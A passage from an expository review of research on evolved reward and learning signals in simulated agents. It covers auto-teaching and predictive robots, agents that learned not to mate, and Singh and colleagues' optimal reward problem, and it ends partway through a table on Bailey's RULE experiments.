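| 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

The robot with the highest fitness was one of the eight. Twelve robots are too few to show that high scorers fail more often, but a high score clearly did not prevent failure.

Godzik and colleagues could not fully reproduce Nolfi and Parisi's original results, even after changing the mutation method and adding crossover. Scores also depended heavily on where the robot and the target started. The experiment therefore shows that robots of this design can fail after the tested period, but not that the 1996 robots would have.

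### Why ten good epochs were not enough

In ten epochs, an auto-teaching robot's action weights move only part of the way toward its teaching weights, so its fitness depends on how it behaves at birth and during the first part of the change. The behavior it would eventually learn has no effect on which robots become parents. Godzik found that within a few hundred epochs at most, the robots behaved much as their teaching networks would have if connected directly to the wheels, and six of the twelve drove more or less straight into a wall.

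An invented example shows how selection can miss the problem. Suppose a robot turns away from a wall in time if a certain output is above 0.5. The output starts at 0.9 and closes 3 percent of the gap to its target t in each epoch, so after k epochs it is

t + (0.9 − t) × 0.97ᵏ

| Epochs of learning | Output with a target of 0.6 | Output with a target of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
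| 25 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| 50 | 0.67 | 0.27 |
| 200 | 0.60 | 0.10 |

Both robots avoid walls for all ten tested epochs. The second starts crashing at epoch 23, long after its genes have been copied or discarded.

A short test can also favour a target that is wrong in the long run. In the earlier example of slow learning, the output had to reach 0.5 within ten steps, and it did so with a target of 0.77. If the agent kept learning after those ten steps, the output would pass 0.5 and rise to 0.77.

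Three of the twelve robots still explored well after 50,000 epochs, so Godzik seems too pessimistic in arguing that it would take a miraculous coincidence for a teaching network to encode good exploration. These three may have kept exploring well because their teaching networks closely resembled their starting action networks. Learning would then change little, and the ten-epoch score would also be a fair test of the behaviour the robot was heading towards.

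Godzik and colleagues dismissed the obvious remedy, a longer life during evolution, because even a tenfold increase would take an unrealistic amount of computing time. Robinson and Bullinaria did use long lives in their seasonal world, and concluded that the best agents could survive indefinitely. Surviving eight winters is better evidence of stability than ten epochs could give, but the simulations stopped at day 5,000, and a slow drift in the weights could still become fatal after that.

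### Learning to predict the senses instead

Godzik and colleagues replaced the teaching network with one that predicts the robot's next sensor readings. They called the design AAA, for action, anticipation and adaptation. The action network turns four sensor inputs into two wheel speeds through a hidden layer. The prediction network takes that layer's activity and the two wheel speeds, and outputs four predicted readings. One step later, the robot compares the predictions with its actual readings, and back-propagation adjusts the weights of both networks. Evolution sets the starting values of all 101 weights. The targets come from the environment, so they are as accurate in epoch 10,000 as in epoch 1.

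In the food-seeking agents of Nolfi, Elman and Parisi, prediction errors didn't change the weights leading from the hidden layer to the movements. In AAA they do, which gives learning more influence over behaviour.

In the 2004 experiments, the best robots from eight of eleven evolutionary runs never crashed in 50,000 epochs. Godzik later found a bug in the weight-update code, and the thesis reports that AAA was less stable than the paper had claimed, although the bug did not affect the conclusion about auto-teaching. In the corrected experiment, Godzik ran 24 AAA networks for 200,000 epochs. Ten never hit a wall, and about ten began crashing before epoch 5,000. These counts are approximate because the thesis lists two of the networks in both groups. None of the 24 failed as early as the worst auto-teaching robots.

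Most of the robots that never crashed into walls still stopped looking for the target, which was their task. They turned more and more tightly until they were circling on the spot. Circling is a natural end point for this kind of learning. Away from the walls the sensors detect almost nothing, so the readings are easy to predict and the small prediction errors barely change the weights. A robot can therefore keep circling indefinitely.

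Godzik also tested what happened when one sensor got stuck at a constant value. The AAA networks soon predicted the stuck reading almost perfectly, which removed the error that might have changed their behaviour, and the robots hit the walls. Prediction error is a reliable signal at any age, but it measures how well a robot predicts its sensor readings, and a robot can do that very well while exploring badly.

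If the networks had learned faster, selection might have been able to act on the long-term results of learning within ten epochs. In a separate test, Godzik found settings that let the networks learn to reproduce random inputs in about 70 epochs instead of 20,000. But when robots evolved with these settings, their fitness never exceeded 1,000, because their outputs changed too gradually for sharp turns.

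Anticipation has worked better in the narrower role of correcting a robot's steering. In *Evolutionary Robotics, Anticipation and the Reality Gap*, Hartland and Bredèche (2006) trained a network in simulation to predict how a robot's wheel commands would change its heading. If the actual change differed from the prediction, a correction rule adjusted the balance between the two wheels, while the evolved controller stayed fixed. This let simulated robots recover from badly calibrated motors. They also tried the method on a real Khepera robot that had to drive straight ahead. An error in heading is direct evidence that the wheels are unbalanced, whereas an error in predicting a wall sensor gives little information about how to search an arena.

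### Agents that learned not to mate

The robots' learning went wrong after the period that counted for selection, but learning can also interfere with reproduction directly. *Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) describes a simulated world in which agents decide when to mate. Fitness was endogenous, and agents died if they ran out of energy or reached 7,300 days of age.

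The world started with 500 agents, 8,000 edible plants and 10,000 poisonous ones. A poisonous plant took away twice as much energy as an edible one provided. From the age of 1,000 days, an agent could propose mating to another agent nearby. If the other accepted, each parent gave the child a third of its own energy.

Evolution shaped the agents' inherited preferences among actions. The agents also learned during life through SARSA, a standard reinforcement-learning method that uses experience to estimate how much reward will follow an action. The reward for an action was the energy the agent gained or lost by taking it. Griffioen and colleagues chose this rule, and no gene could alter it.

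Under this rule, mating is usually the worst thing an adult can do. In an invented example, an agent with 900 units of energy loses 300 by mating, while one with 90 loses only 30. The best-fed agents can most easily spare the energy for a child, but they receive the largest penalty for having one. Looking further ahead would not help them, since the child never returns the energy.

Inherited preferences could not overrule this lesson. With brackets added so that the probabilities sum to one, the chance of choosing action i is

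pᵢ = lᵢ(1 + gᵢ) / Σⱼ lⱼ(1 + gⱼ)

Here l is the learned preference and g the inherited one, both scaled between 0 and 1, with negative values counted as 0. If an agent's learned preference for mating falls to 0, it will not choose to mate, however strong its inherited preference is. (If every learned value is negative, the agent takes the least bad action, which is unlikely to be mating.) From then on the agent mates only when it picks actions at random to explore, and the share of decisions made at random fell from 50 percent at birth to 5 percent by day 2,000.

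Populations that evolved without learning died out after about 1,000 days. The founders were at most a year old at the start, so none could mate before about day 635, and evolution had hardly begun by the time the populations died out. Populations that learned with the energy reward lasted much longer, but they had almost disappeared by day 15,000. Their agents were mating about once every 3,000 days, while the agents' average age was only about 1,000 days.

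Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy penalty for mating with a fixed reward of 0, 10,000 or 1,000,000, and the populations survived. Even a reward of 0 was enough, because almost every other action except eating costs energy. Higher rewards led to more mating and faster improvement at choosing edible plants, perhaps because more births gave selection more agents to act on.

For the first 1,000 days, the learners chose plants no better than agents that only evolved, so their early survival was not due to better recognition of poison. They often did nothing, which saved energy. In a milder world, where poison took away only as much energy as food provided, populations could survive by evolution alone, and learning was a handicap. Learners mated less and their populations improved more slowly at choosing plants, because learning kept poorly adapted agents alive.

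### When selection can correct a learning signal

The robots' teaching signals were genetic, so selection could have improved them, but the harm they caused came too late to affect fitness. A longer test would have exposed it. The mating agents' reward left them with fewer descendants from early on, but selection could not improve it because they all had the same reward and could not pass on a better one. A longer test would only have confirmed that their populations were dying out.

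The mating experiment shows that learning will follow a reward that discourages reproduction even while the population collapses, and that energy is a poor substitute for fitness when having children uses energy. It is not evidence that evolution tends to produce such rewards, because the mating reward was not in the genome. Griffioen and colleagues suggest putting it there so that it could evolve. Agents born with a negative reward would soon stop mating, while those with a reward of 0 or more would go on having children, so selection should strongly favour the second group. But the population would need to contain some agents from that group before it became too small to recover.

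Learning signals can fail at untested ages even when fitness is endogenous and no experimenter decides when a life ends. Suppose an agent has a 0.1 percent chance of dying at each step and the same chance of having a child at every age. The share of its expected offspring born after age a is then

0.999ᵃ

This is 37 percent at step 1,000 but only 0.7 percent at step 5,000. A mutation that makes learning fatal at step 5,000 would reduce an agent's expected offspring by 0.7 percent. By the formula used earlier for shielding, such a mutation is about half as likely as a harmless one to take over a population of 100. Biologists explain ageing partly in the same way, since selection does little to remove genes that do harm only at ages few animals reach.

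Good behaviour over a normal lifespan is therefore weak evidence of how an evolved evaluation function will shape an agent's behaviour if the agent lives much longer. If a researcher protected agents in a world like AL from hunger and carnivores, many would reach ages at which selection had barely shaped their learning. Some might keep behaving well, as four of Godzik's twelve auto-teaching robots did, but the researcher would have to run them that long to find out which.

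## From evolved evaluations to the optimal reward problem

The experiments of the 1990s showed that selection can shape a learning signal, but none of them defined the best signal for an agent to inherit. Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed a definition in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* (2009). They wanted to explain why animals play and explore when neither activity feeds them. They argued that evolution favours whatever reward makes a learning animal fittest over its whole life, even if that reward does not resemble fitness.

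### The definition

To judge a reward function by this standard, a researcher takes a particular learning agent, lets it learn from the reward for a whole life, and measures its fitness. The researcher then averages over many lives in different environments. The optimal reward function is the one with the highest average among those allowed. Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), give a formula, which in slightly simplified notation is

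r∗ = arg max (over r in R) of 𝔼[F(h)], where E ∼ P and h ∼ ⟨A(r), E⟩

- A is the agent, including its learning rule, its memory and all its settings except the reward.
- R is the set of allowed reward functions, and r is one of them. It turns what the agent has observed and done into a number.
- A(r) is the agent when it learns from r.
- E is an environment, and P is the probability distribution that it comes from. The sign ∼ means "drawn at random from".
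- h is a history, the full record of what the agent observes and does in its life. ⟨A(r), E⟩ is the distribution of histories that result when A(r) lives in E.
- F is the fitness function, which gives a whole history one score.
- 𝔼 is the average over environments and over chance events within a life. "Arg max" picks the r that makes this average largest, and r∗ is that optimal reward function.

The agent learns from r and never receives F. The formula does not specify how to find r∗, so evolution is only one possible method.

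Singh and colleagues require R to include a fitness-based reward, whose total over a life equals fitness. If F counts children, this reward could be 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. The optimal reward function therefore gives an agent at least as high an average fitness as the fitness-based reward would. This is true by definition, so experiments are needed to show whether the optimal reward function is strictly better, and what it rewards.

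### A reward for drinking when only eating counts

In the hungry-thirsty experiment, an agent lives for 75,000 steps on a 6-by-6 grid that walls divide into four rooms. One corner has food and another has water. Fitness rises by one for each step the agent is not hungry, and eating keeps hunger away for one step. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink thirst returns with probability 0.1 on each step. The locations of the food and water vary between lives, so each agent has to learn them.

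The agent used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates, one for each action in each situation, of the discounted reward to expect. Singh and colleagues let the reward depend only on hunger and thirst and tried 3,240 reward functions. The best one had these values:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry nearly all the time, so the first row matters most. A hungry agent receives 0.04 less reward when it is also thirsty, although both states count the same toward fitness. Every reward function that beat the best fitness-based one penalized thirst in this way, and fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04. Some reward functions kept agents free of thirst for much more of their lives, but those agents ate too rarely.

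The most obvious reward, a positive number after a meal and 0 otherwise, did very badly, and Singh and colleagues suspect that it made the agent explore too little. Because the estimates in the table start close to 0, a small negative reward for an ordinary hungry step soon makes any action the agent tries look worse than the ones it hasn't tried, so it works through the alternatives. A reward of 0 doesn't have this effect. So Singh and colleagues also tested fitness-based rewards with two freely chosen values, one for steps that raise fitness and one for all other steps. The best reward function beat these too, so its advantage did not come only from a negative reward for ordinary steps.

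In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) used genetic programming to evolve reward functions for the same task. The evolved functions outperformed the one found by the exhaustive search, which could only try values at fixed intervals.

### A reward for opening boxes

The second experiment places boxes in two of the corners. A closed box always contains food. When the agent opens it, the box stays half-open for one step, during which the agent can eat, and is then fully open and empty. An open box closes with probability 0.1 on each step. Fitness counts only meals. Singh and colleagues tried about 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the agent's hunger and the state of the boxes. They found the following values for lives of 10,000 steps.

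| Situation | Best reward | Best fitness-based reward |
|---|---|---|
| Just ate, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Just ate, one box open | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.005 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.005 |

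The best reward function gives the agent a positive reward for opening a box before it has eaten anything. In another version of the experiment, agents lived for 20,000 steps and the boxes stayed empty for the first half. Agents with the best reward spent that half running between the boxes and opening them, so they were ready to eat the food as soon as it appeared. Agents with the best fitness-based reward began to learn only then that opening boxes leads to food.

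Singh and colleagues regard this behaviour as a simple form of play. It emerged from the search only because they had let the reward depend on the boxes and not just on hunger.

Dabney and Barto (2010), in *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization*, repeated the experiment with a different learning rule. Over 30 environments, a handwritten reward based on fitness led to 11,847 meals, and the reward from an exhaustive search led to 13,374, or 13 percent more. They also started from a random reward function and improved it by calculating how small changes to it would affect fitness. After 30 simulated lives, this method found a reward that led to 13,833 meals. Testing 54,000 reward functions in 200 environments each, as Singh and colleagues did, takes 10.8 million lives for every setting of the learning rule. Sorg, Lewis and Singh (2010), in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, developed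 a related method that improves the reward during an agent's life.

Singh and colleagues found that agents with the best reward ran back and forth between the boxes to get food, and argue that this beats waiting at one box in most environments. Dabney and Barto argue instead that waiting is optimal, because the box is more likely than not to close before the agent could reach the other one. But that probability doesn't determine which strategy yields more meals. An agent that waits eats about once every 12 steps, with an average of ten spent waiting, one opening the box and one eating. An agent that alternates has to walk between the boxes and sometimes wait for the next one to close. It would eat about once every 10 steps if the boxes are 5 steps apart, every 11 if they are 7 apart, every 13 if they are 10 apart, and every 17 if they are 15 apart.

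If every move succeeds, alternating is therefore better in half of the layouts and waiting is better in the other half. Some moves failed in the original experiment, which favours waiting. The reward for opening boxes probably helped more by teaching agents early to open boxes at all than by making them visit both boxes.

### Why fitness itself can be a poor reward

A simplified version of the hungry-thirsty world, with invented numbers, shows how an agent can gain fitness by learning from a reward other than fitness. The agent has food and water beside it and chooses on each step whether to eat or drink. Each meal adds 1 to its fitness but has a one-in-ten chance of making it thirsty, and a thirsty agent can't eat until it drinks. Drinking uses energy and lowers fitness by 0.1. The agent lives for 1,100 steps and isn't thirsty at the start. It is short-sighted, so it learns only the immediate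 reward for each action and picks the action with the higher reward.

Suppose the reward is fitness itself. When the agent is thirsty, trying to eat brings 0 and drinking brings −0.1, so it keeps trying to eat for the rest of its life, after only about ten meals. Now suppose the agent also gets a bonus of 0.5 for drinking. When it is thirsty, drinking brings 0.4 and trying to eat brings 0, so it drinks. When it isn't thirsty, eating brings 1 and drinking brings 0.4, so it eats. It averages ten meals per drink, so it goes through about 100 cycles of 11 steps in its life, and its fitness is 100 × (10 − 0.1) = 990.

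| Reward | Steps the agent looks ahead | When thirsty | When not thirsty | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | Tries to eat | Eats | 10 |
| Fitness, plus 0.5 for drinking | 1 | Drinks | Eats | 990 |
| Fitness, plus 2 for drinking | 1 | Drinks | Drinks | −110 |
| Fitness | 2 | Drinks | Eats | 990 |

The figures exclude mistakes the agent makes while learning. The bonus works only if it is between 0.1 and 1.1. A smaller one doesn't offset the 0.1 penalty for drinking, and a larger one makes the agent drink instead of eating. An agent that looks two steps ahead needs no bonus, because drinking and then eating brings −0.1 + 1 = 0.9, so the proxy reward is better than fitness only because the agent is short-sighted.

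Singh and colleagues quote the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels, who reached a similar conclusion about people. If people fully understood the causes and statistics of their world, a desire for descendants alone would serve evolution better than one supplemented by desires for food and sex. People lack that understanding, so the additional desires are useful.

### Shallow plans, poor memory and short lives

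Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this idea by varying how far ahead an agent could plan. The agent lived on a grid of 3 by 3 cells with three dead-end corridors and ate worms. There was always one worm, at the end of a corridor, and when the agent ate it another appeared at the end of one of the other two. The agent's reward was

r = β₁ × m + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

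where m is 1 if the agent has just eaten and 0 otherwise, and c is the number of steps since it last took the same action in the same situation. The second term is 0 for an action the agent has just taken there, 0.5 if it took that action two steps ago, and close to 1 if it hasn't done so for a long time. A positive β₂ therefore rewards the agent for doing what it hasn't done lately. Setting β₁ to 1 and β₂ to 0 makes the reward equal to fitness.

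An agent that could plan eight or more steps ahead could always foresee its next meal, and no reward did better than fitness. An agent that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its reward. Between these extremes, the best reward led to more meals than using fitness as the reward, and in some cases it helped at least as much as planning two steps further ahead. Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would never gain from a reward other than fitness.

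In the next experiment, the agent could plan any number of steps ahead, but it couldn't see a worm until they were in the same cell. It also couldn't remember which corridors it had checked since it last ate. Singh and colleagues report the number of worms that agents ate in 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 environments.

| Reward | β₁ | β₂ | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
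| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

With fitness as its reward, the agent did far worse than one that moved at random. It learned a model that predicted food wherever it had found food before, and it got stuck acting on this false prediction. The best reward left the model just as wrong but kept the agent moving to places it hadn't visited recently. This only partly made up for the agent's lack of memory. In longer runs, Sorg and colleagues found that agents with the best reward ate 0.075 worms per step, while an agent that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.115.

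Sorg (2011) showed in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that a short life can also make fitness a poor reward. The agent in the experiment could eat either worms, worth 0.04 in fitness, or fish, worth 1. Eating worms was easy to learn, but to catch a fish the agent had to carry a worm across the grid without eating it, which took about 12,000 steps to learn. For lives of between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward function strongly rewarded worms and penalized fish, even though fish were worth more in fitness. The agent could have learned to fish in that time, but would have had too little time left to benefit. For lives of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward function favoured fish and penalized worms.

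The reversal made only a small difference to fitness, because agents with the best fitness-based reward also ate worms in short lives. The gain was larger in long lives. Fishing became worthwhile in lives of 26,000 steps with the best reward function, but only in lives of 40,000 steps with the best fitness-based reward. The lifespan at which agents should switch to fishing also depended on how often they moved at random, because random moves made it harder to carry a worm without eating it. The optimal reward function therefore depends on the learner as well as the world.

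The researchers designed all these small worlds to expose particular limits. They also chose rewards they expected to help, so the results show that a different reward can make up for an agent's limits, but not how often evolution would find one. But Sorg and colleagues got a similar result on acrobot, a standard test in which a program learns to swing up a two-jointed arm. Rewarding the height of the arm's tip helped at every level of detail in the learner's representation except the coarsest.

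The best reward for an agent can therefore differ from fitness. For example, when agents' lives were too short for fishing to be worthwhile, the best reward penalized eating fish. Potential-based shaping can't replace such rewards in general, because it leaves the best policies unchanged, and these agents may never reach those policies.

### How much of the theory was already in ERL?

Most parts of the formula have a counterpart in Ackley and Littman's experiment.

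| Part of the formula | Boxes and hungry-thirsty experiments | ERL in AL |
|---|---|---|
| Agent, A | A Q-learner with no useful inborn behaviour | A CRBP learner whose starting action weights also evolve |
| Environments, E and P | Grids with randomly placed food, water or boxes | One shared world that includes all the other agents |
| Allowed rewards, R | 3,240 or about 54,000 tables of values | Changes in the output of any single-layer evaluation network |
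| History, h | A life of fixed length | A life that ends when the agent dies |
| Fitness, F | A count of meals or of steps without hunger | No formula |
| Choice of r | The highest average fitness in a search | Births and deaths |

ERL lacks an explicit fitness function, and adding one would be hard. A researcher could count each agent's children, but that number depends on the other agents, which eat the same plants. An evaluation that leads to many children while it is rare might lead to few once every agent has it. The formula also assumes a fixed distribution of environments, whereas in AL the environment changes as the population evolves. The creatures that Ackley edited by hand illustrate the problem, since they did better as individuals but formed smaller populations.

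Ackley and Littman did not search for the best evaluation. Singh and colleagues compared rewards in the same kind of agent, but evolution in AL changes inborn behaviour and evaluations together, so good inborn behaviour can shield a bad evaluation from selection. Sorg and colleagues define an agent whose reward and other settings are jointly optimal, which is closer to ERL. In their experiments, they kept the other settings fixed because the joint search was intractable.

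Most importantly, Ackley and Littman didn't test agents that learned from fitness directly. They compared ERL with populations that lacked learning, evolution or both, so we can't conclude from their results that an evolved evaluation is a better reward than fitness. In the 2026 version of AL, the evaluation network couldn't represent a reward for births because agents can't sense them. The set of allowed rewards, R, therefore doesn't include a fitness-based reward, so the best reward in R is no longer guaranteed to be at least as good as fitness.

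Researchers could run the missing comparison by giving agents a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 otherwise. Under ERL's one-step learning rule, this reward would strengthen only the move just before a birth. It would probably work badly for the same reason that the short-sighted agent in the invented example never drank.

ERL agents also learn from changes in their evaluation, while the agents in the later experiments learn from the reward itself. Dabney and Barto showed how much this can matter in a grid of three rooms with a single goal. They calculated the value of each situation for an agent that behaves optimally. When they used these values as rewards, the agent settled into a loop away from the goal and did no better than with random negative rewards. The agent was among the best when they instead rewarded changes in value and added the fitness-based reward. An evaluation network that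 works well in ERL could therefore fail badly as a reward for a learner that adds up its rewards over time.

Ackley and Littman anticipated the later theory's central arrangement, in which agents learn from an inherited signal and selection acts on how their lives turn out, but they did not define an optimal signal or test whether it would differ from fitness. Nolfi and Parisi came closer to that test in 1994, when they found that an evolved teaching input worked better than the desired response itself.

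### What the later authors wrote about Ackley and Littman

When Singh, Lewis and Barto published their framework in 2009, they described ERL and a recent study by Uchibe and Doya as closer to their aims than other work on rewards. They said ERL differed from their own work because Ackley and Littman had no theoretical framework and because ERL "directly evolves secondary reward functions".

A secondary reward is one that becomes rewarding because the animal learns that it predicts a primary, or innate, one. ERL agents use their evaluations like secondary rewards, since a rise in the evaluation reinforces behaviour just as a rise in learned value does in other programs. But the evaluations come from a network that evolution has hard-wired, and Singh and colleagues define rewards hard-wired by evolution as primary.

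Their 2010 paper doesn't repeat this description. It lists two papers by Ackley and Littman among several studies that used evolution to search for reward functions, and says these studies did not directly address its questions about motivation. It names a study by Elfwing and colleagues as the closest to its own. Niekum also describes Ackley and Littman as searching for reward functions, but adds that they analysed their results only in terms of evolutionary biology. Dabney and Barto cite them only as an example of an evolutionary method.

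In these citations, the later researchers treat ERL as earlier work on a related problem, but not as the source of the framework. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, says the framework was inspired in part by Samuelson and Swinkels, who asked why people want anything besides descendants. Sorg also describes their paper as influential, and names research on curiosity and other intrinsic motivation in learning programs as a precursor. The review of related work in the same chapter does not mention Ackley and Littman.

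ERL may still have influenced the framework in ways the authors didn't record, especially as Barto had worked on reinforcement learning since before 1991. But their resemblance isn't good evidence of influence, because anyone who asks how evolution could shape a learning animal is likely to separate the animal's reward from its fitness. Samuelson and Swinkels made the same separation in economics. Neither the 2009 paper nor the 2010 paper cites Nolfi and Parisi's work on teaching inputs.

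## Later simulations that evolve rewards for learning agents

Singh and colleagues searched for good rewards from outside the simulated world. Eiji Uchibe, Stefan Elfwing and Kenji Doya instead used embodied evolution, in which robots or simulated agents reproduce and die under local rules and no central program picks the parents. In 2011, they and Henrik Christensen used it to evolve supplementary rewards and the settings of a reinforcement-learning method. Kanagawa and Doya (2024) evolved the whole reward function in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, so even the reward for food had to evolve through births and deaths.

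### Rewards for eating and moving

Kanagawa and Doya's agents are circles on a flat field. They move by pushing with one force on the left side of the body and another on the right, and they eat by touching food with their front. Each agent inherits two weights, and its reward at each step is

r = w_food × n + 0.01 × w_act × |a|

where n is the number of food items it has just eaten and |a| is the strength of its push. Kanagawa and Doya expected w_food to become positive, like the pleasure of eating, and w_act to become negative, like fatigue.

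A food item provides one unit of energy, which an agent uses up in 1,000 steps if it stands still and in about 300 if it pushes at full power. An agent is more likely to die as it ages or loses energy, and more likely to have a child as it gains energy. The child receives 40 percent of its parent's energy and a copy of the two weights with random changes. Fitness therefore arises from survival and reproduction within the simulation, as it did in AL.

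Newborns don't inherit any behaviour. Each one starts with a random neural network and learns by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard deep reinforcement-learning method that limits how much the network changes after each batch of experience. The ERL experiments had no population in which only the goals evolve. Because these agents have no inborn skills to compensate for a bad reward, selection acts on a reward only through what agents learn from it.

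Each run began with 50 founders whose weights were close to zero, and it lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. In all five runs, w_food became positive for nearly all agents, usually above 4. In three runs w_act became slightly negative, but in the other two it became largely positive, even though pushing harder costs energy.

Kanagawa and Doya guess that a reward for movement helps newborns explore, because it gives them something to learn from before they have found any food. This is plausible because PPO updated the network only once every 1,024 steps and the average agent lived for 6,310 steps, which allowed about six updates. Later in life, the same reward could outweigh the reward for food. If the weights on movement and food are both 5 and |a| runs from 0 to 1, pushing at full power for 1,000 steps earns 50, while the single item that an average agent eats in that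 time earns 5. Kanagawa and Doya suggest letting rewards change between childhood and adulthood.

Chance could also explain the large positive values. Each birth adds noise from a Cauchy distribution, which sometimes produces very large jumps. After g generations, the typical size of the accumulated change is 0.02 × g, or 7 after 350 generations if we ignore the limits of −10 and 10 on the weights. Because the agents in a run are related, one lineage's drift can move the whole population.

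Kanagawa and Doya compared their results with random walks and concluded that selection had acted on the reward weights. This is convincing for food, since drift alone would make w_food positive in all five runs only one time in 32. The signs of the movement weights are weaker evidence because they split three to two, which is the most likely split by chance. The small negative movement weights are better evidence of selection than the large positive ones, because a drifting weight would have only about a 9 percent chance of ending up within 1 of zero.

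Kanagawa and Doya also varied the size of the field and the places where food appeared.

| World | Average life (steps) | Food eaten per 1,000 steps | Food weight | Movement weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,310 | 1.0 | Positive, mostly above 4 | Slightly negative or largely positive |
| Larger field | 5,718 | 0.8 | Positive | Positive or negative, slightly lower than baseline |
| Smaller field | 120,668 | 4.5 | Slightly positive | No clear tendency |
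| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 3.9 | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Food that relocates | 6,794 | 1.0 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative in all five runs |

Kanagawa and Doya conclude that too much food can stop rewards from evolving, because agents survive regardless of what they learn. But agents on the smaller field also lived about 19 times as long as those in the baseline world. A population of the same size would therefore have had about a nineteenth as many births in the same number of steps, and the reward weights can change only at births. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of generations would show how much of the difference came from weak selection.

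In the relocation experiment, food appeared around one corner of the field and moved to the next corner after the agents had eaten 1,000 items. Agents lived about as long and ate about as much as in the baseline world, so difficulty doesn't explain why the reward for movement became negative. Kanagawa and Doya argue that uneven food makes learning more important, which favours rewards that save energy.

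Rewards for less important foods were unstable. When some items provided only 0.2 units of energy, their weight ranged from negative to positive, perhaps because disliking poor food keeps agents searching for better food. When some items were poisonous, the weight for poison became positive in most runs, a clear case of divergence because eating poison always reduces energy.

Eating poison may have reduced an agent's energy too little for selection to correct the behavior quickly. The world held up to 120 normal items and 40 poisonous ones, and the paper gives the energy from poison as −0.4 in one place and −0.6 in another. For every three normal items, an agent that ate everything it met would gain 3 units and lose at most 0.6 from one poisonous item, so it would keep at least 80 percent of the energy it could have had by avoiding poison. It would also have a third more meals to learn from,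 which might help a newborn learn to approach and bite things.

The experiment shows that births and deaths can produce a liking for food from almost nothing. It doesn't show whether the evolved rewards were better for survival than a simple reward for food, because Kanagawa and Doya didn't test any population with a fixed reward. The reward for movement may have helped the agents explore, or it may have been a mistake they could survive. Kanagawa and Doya had also chosen rates of energy use at which no population died out. In preliminary tests where movement used twice as much energy, all ten populations died out.

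### Fear of predators and attraction to danger

An agent can't learn from an attack that kills it, so evolution seems likely to supply an inherited dislike of the sight of predators. Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, tested this by letting prey and predators evolve together. They added two terms to the reward, one for how close the nearest visible prey is and one for the nearest visible predator. A negative weight on the predator term acts as fear, and a positive weight on the prey term encourages prey to form groups.

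Fear became the most common trait among prey in three of the five runs. In the other two, most prey evolved a positive weight on predators and a strongly positive weight on other prey. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that living in groups had replaced individual escape as a defence.

One run contained both types. About halfway through, the prey split into two lineages, and the more fearful one turned away from predators more sharply and lived in smaller groups. The lineages coexisted for millions of steps before the more fearful one became more numerous, so a positive weight on predators isn't necessarily fatal. It isn't necessarily useful either, because these agents reproduce asexually, and a harmful liking for predators could have spread by being inherited together with a useful liking for company.

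Kanagawa and Doya then replaced the predators with stationary pitfalls. Touching one took 10 units of energy from an agent, about a third to a half of what it needed to reproduce. The reward weight on seeing pitfalls became positive in all five surviving runs. Uneaten food had collected around the pitfalls, so agents that approached them found more to eat, although many died there. The positive weight looks like an attraction to danger unless one knows that the pitfalls marked the best feeding grounds. Whether a reward diverges from fitness depends on what its inputs predict in a given environment.

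Predators with large mouths, which caught prey easily, evolved a negative reward for eating. In one run where the predators went extinct, their rewards for eating and for seeing prey were strongly positive just before the prey population crashed. Kanagawa and Doya infer that less greedy predators may hunt more sustainably. But a predator that holds back leaves prey for its competitors, so restraint would benefit the population more than the individual.

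Chance is again a serious alternative explanation. Only about 22 of these predators were alive at a time, and under default conditions predators went through at most 59 generations in a run. In a population of that size, a mutation that reduces its carriers' offspring by 5 percent is 29 percent as likely to take over as a harmless one, according to the formula used earlier for shielding.

The published averages also leave out runs in which the population died out. In the world with the most food, Kanagawa and Doya used only five of 13 runs. Their results therefore describe the rewards of surviving populations. Comparing these with the rewards in the discarded runs would be a better way to find out which evolved rewards endanger a population.

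### Rewards that depend on a mother's experience

In Kanagawa and Doya's simulations, what a parent experiences doesn't change the reward weights it passes on. *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) made the inherited reward depend on experience, using a method called Reward Updating through Learning and Expectation (RULE). RULE is Lamarckian, like a method Ackley and Littman tried elsewhere, but the parent passes on altered goals instead of learned behaviour.

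Bailey's creatures, called Ents, eat plants and each other, mate, and die of hunger, injury or old age. Their reward is a weighted sum of food eaten, children born, pain and gains in four currencies, one of which is coins. An Ent inherits the weights from its mother, along with a record of how much reward of each kind to expect by each age. The weight for pain never changes, but an Ent adjusts the others when it gives birth. It compares its own totals with the record, then raises a weight by a fixed amount if it has received more of that reward than expected and lowers it if it has received less. Its child inherits the adjusted weights.

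Coins don't benefit an Ent, and collecting them takes time away from eating and mating. Bailey trained a population with a coin weight of 0.3, the same as the weight for food, and then steadily increased the supply from 10 coins every ten seconds to over 100.

| What could change | Populations that survived a slower increase | Populations that survived a faster increase |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
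| Bodies, through genetic evolution | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
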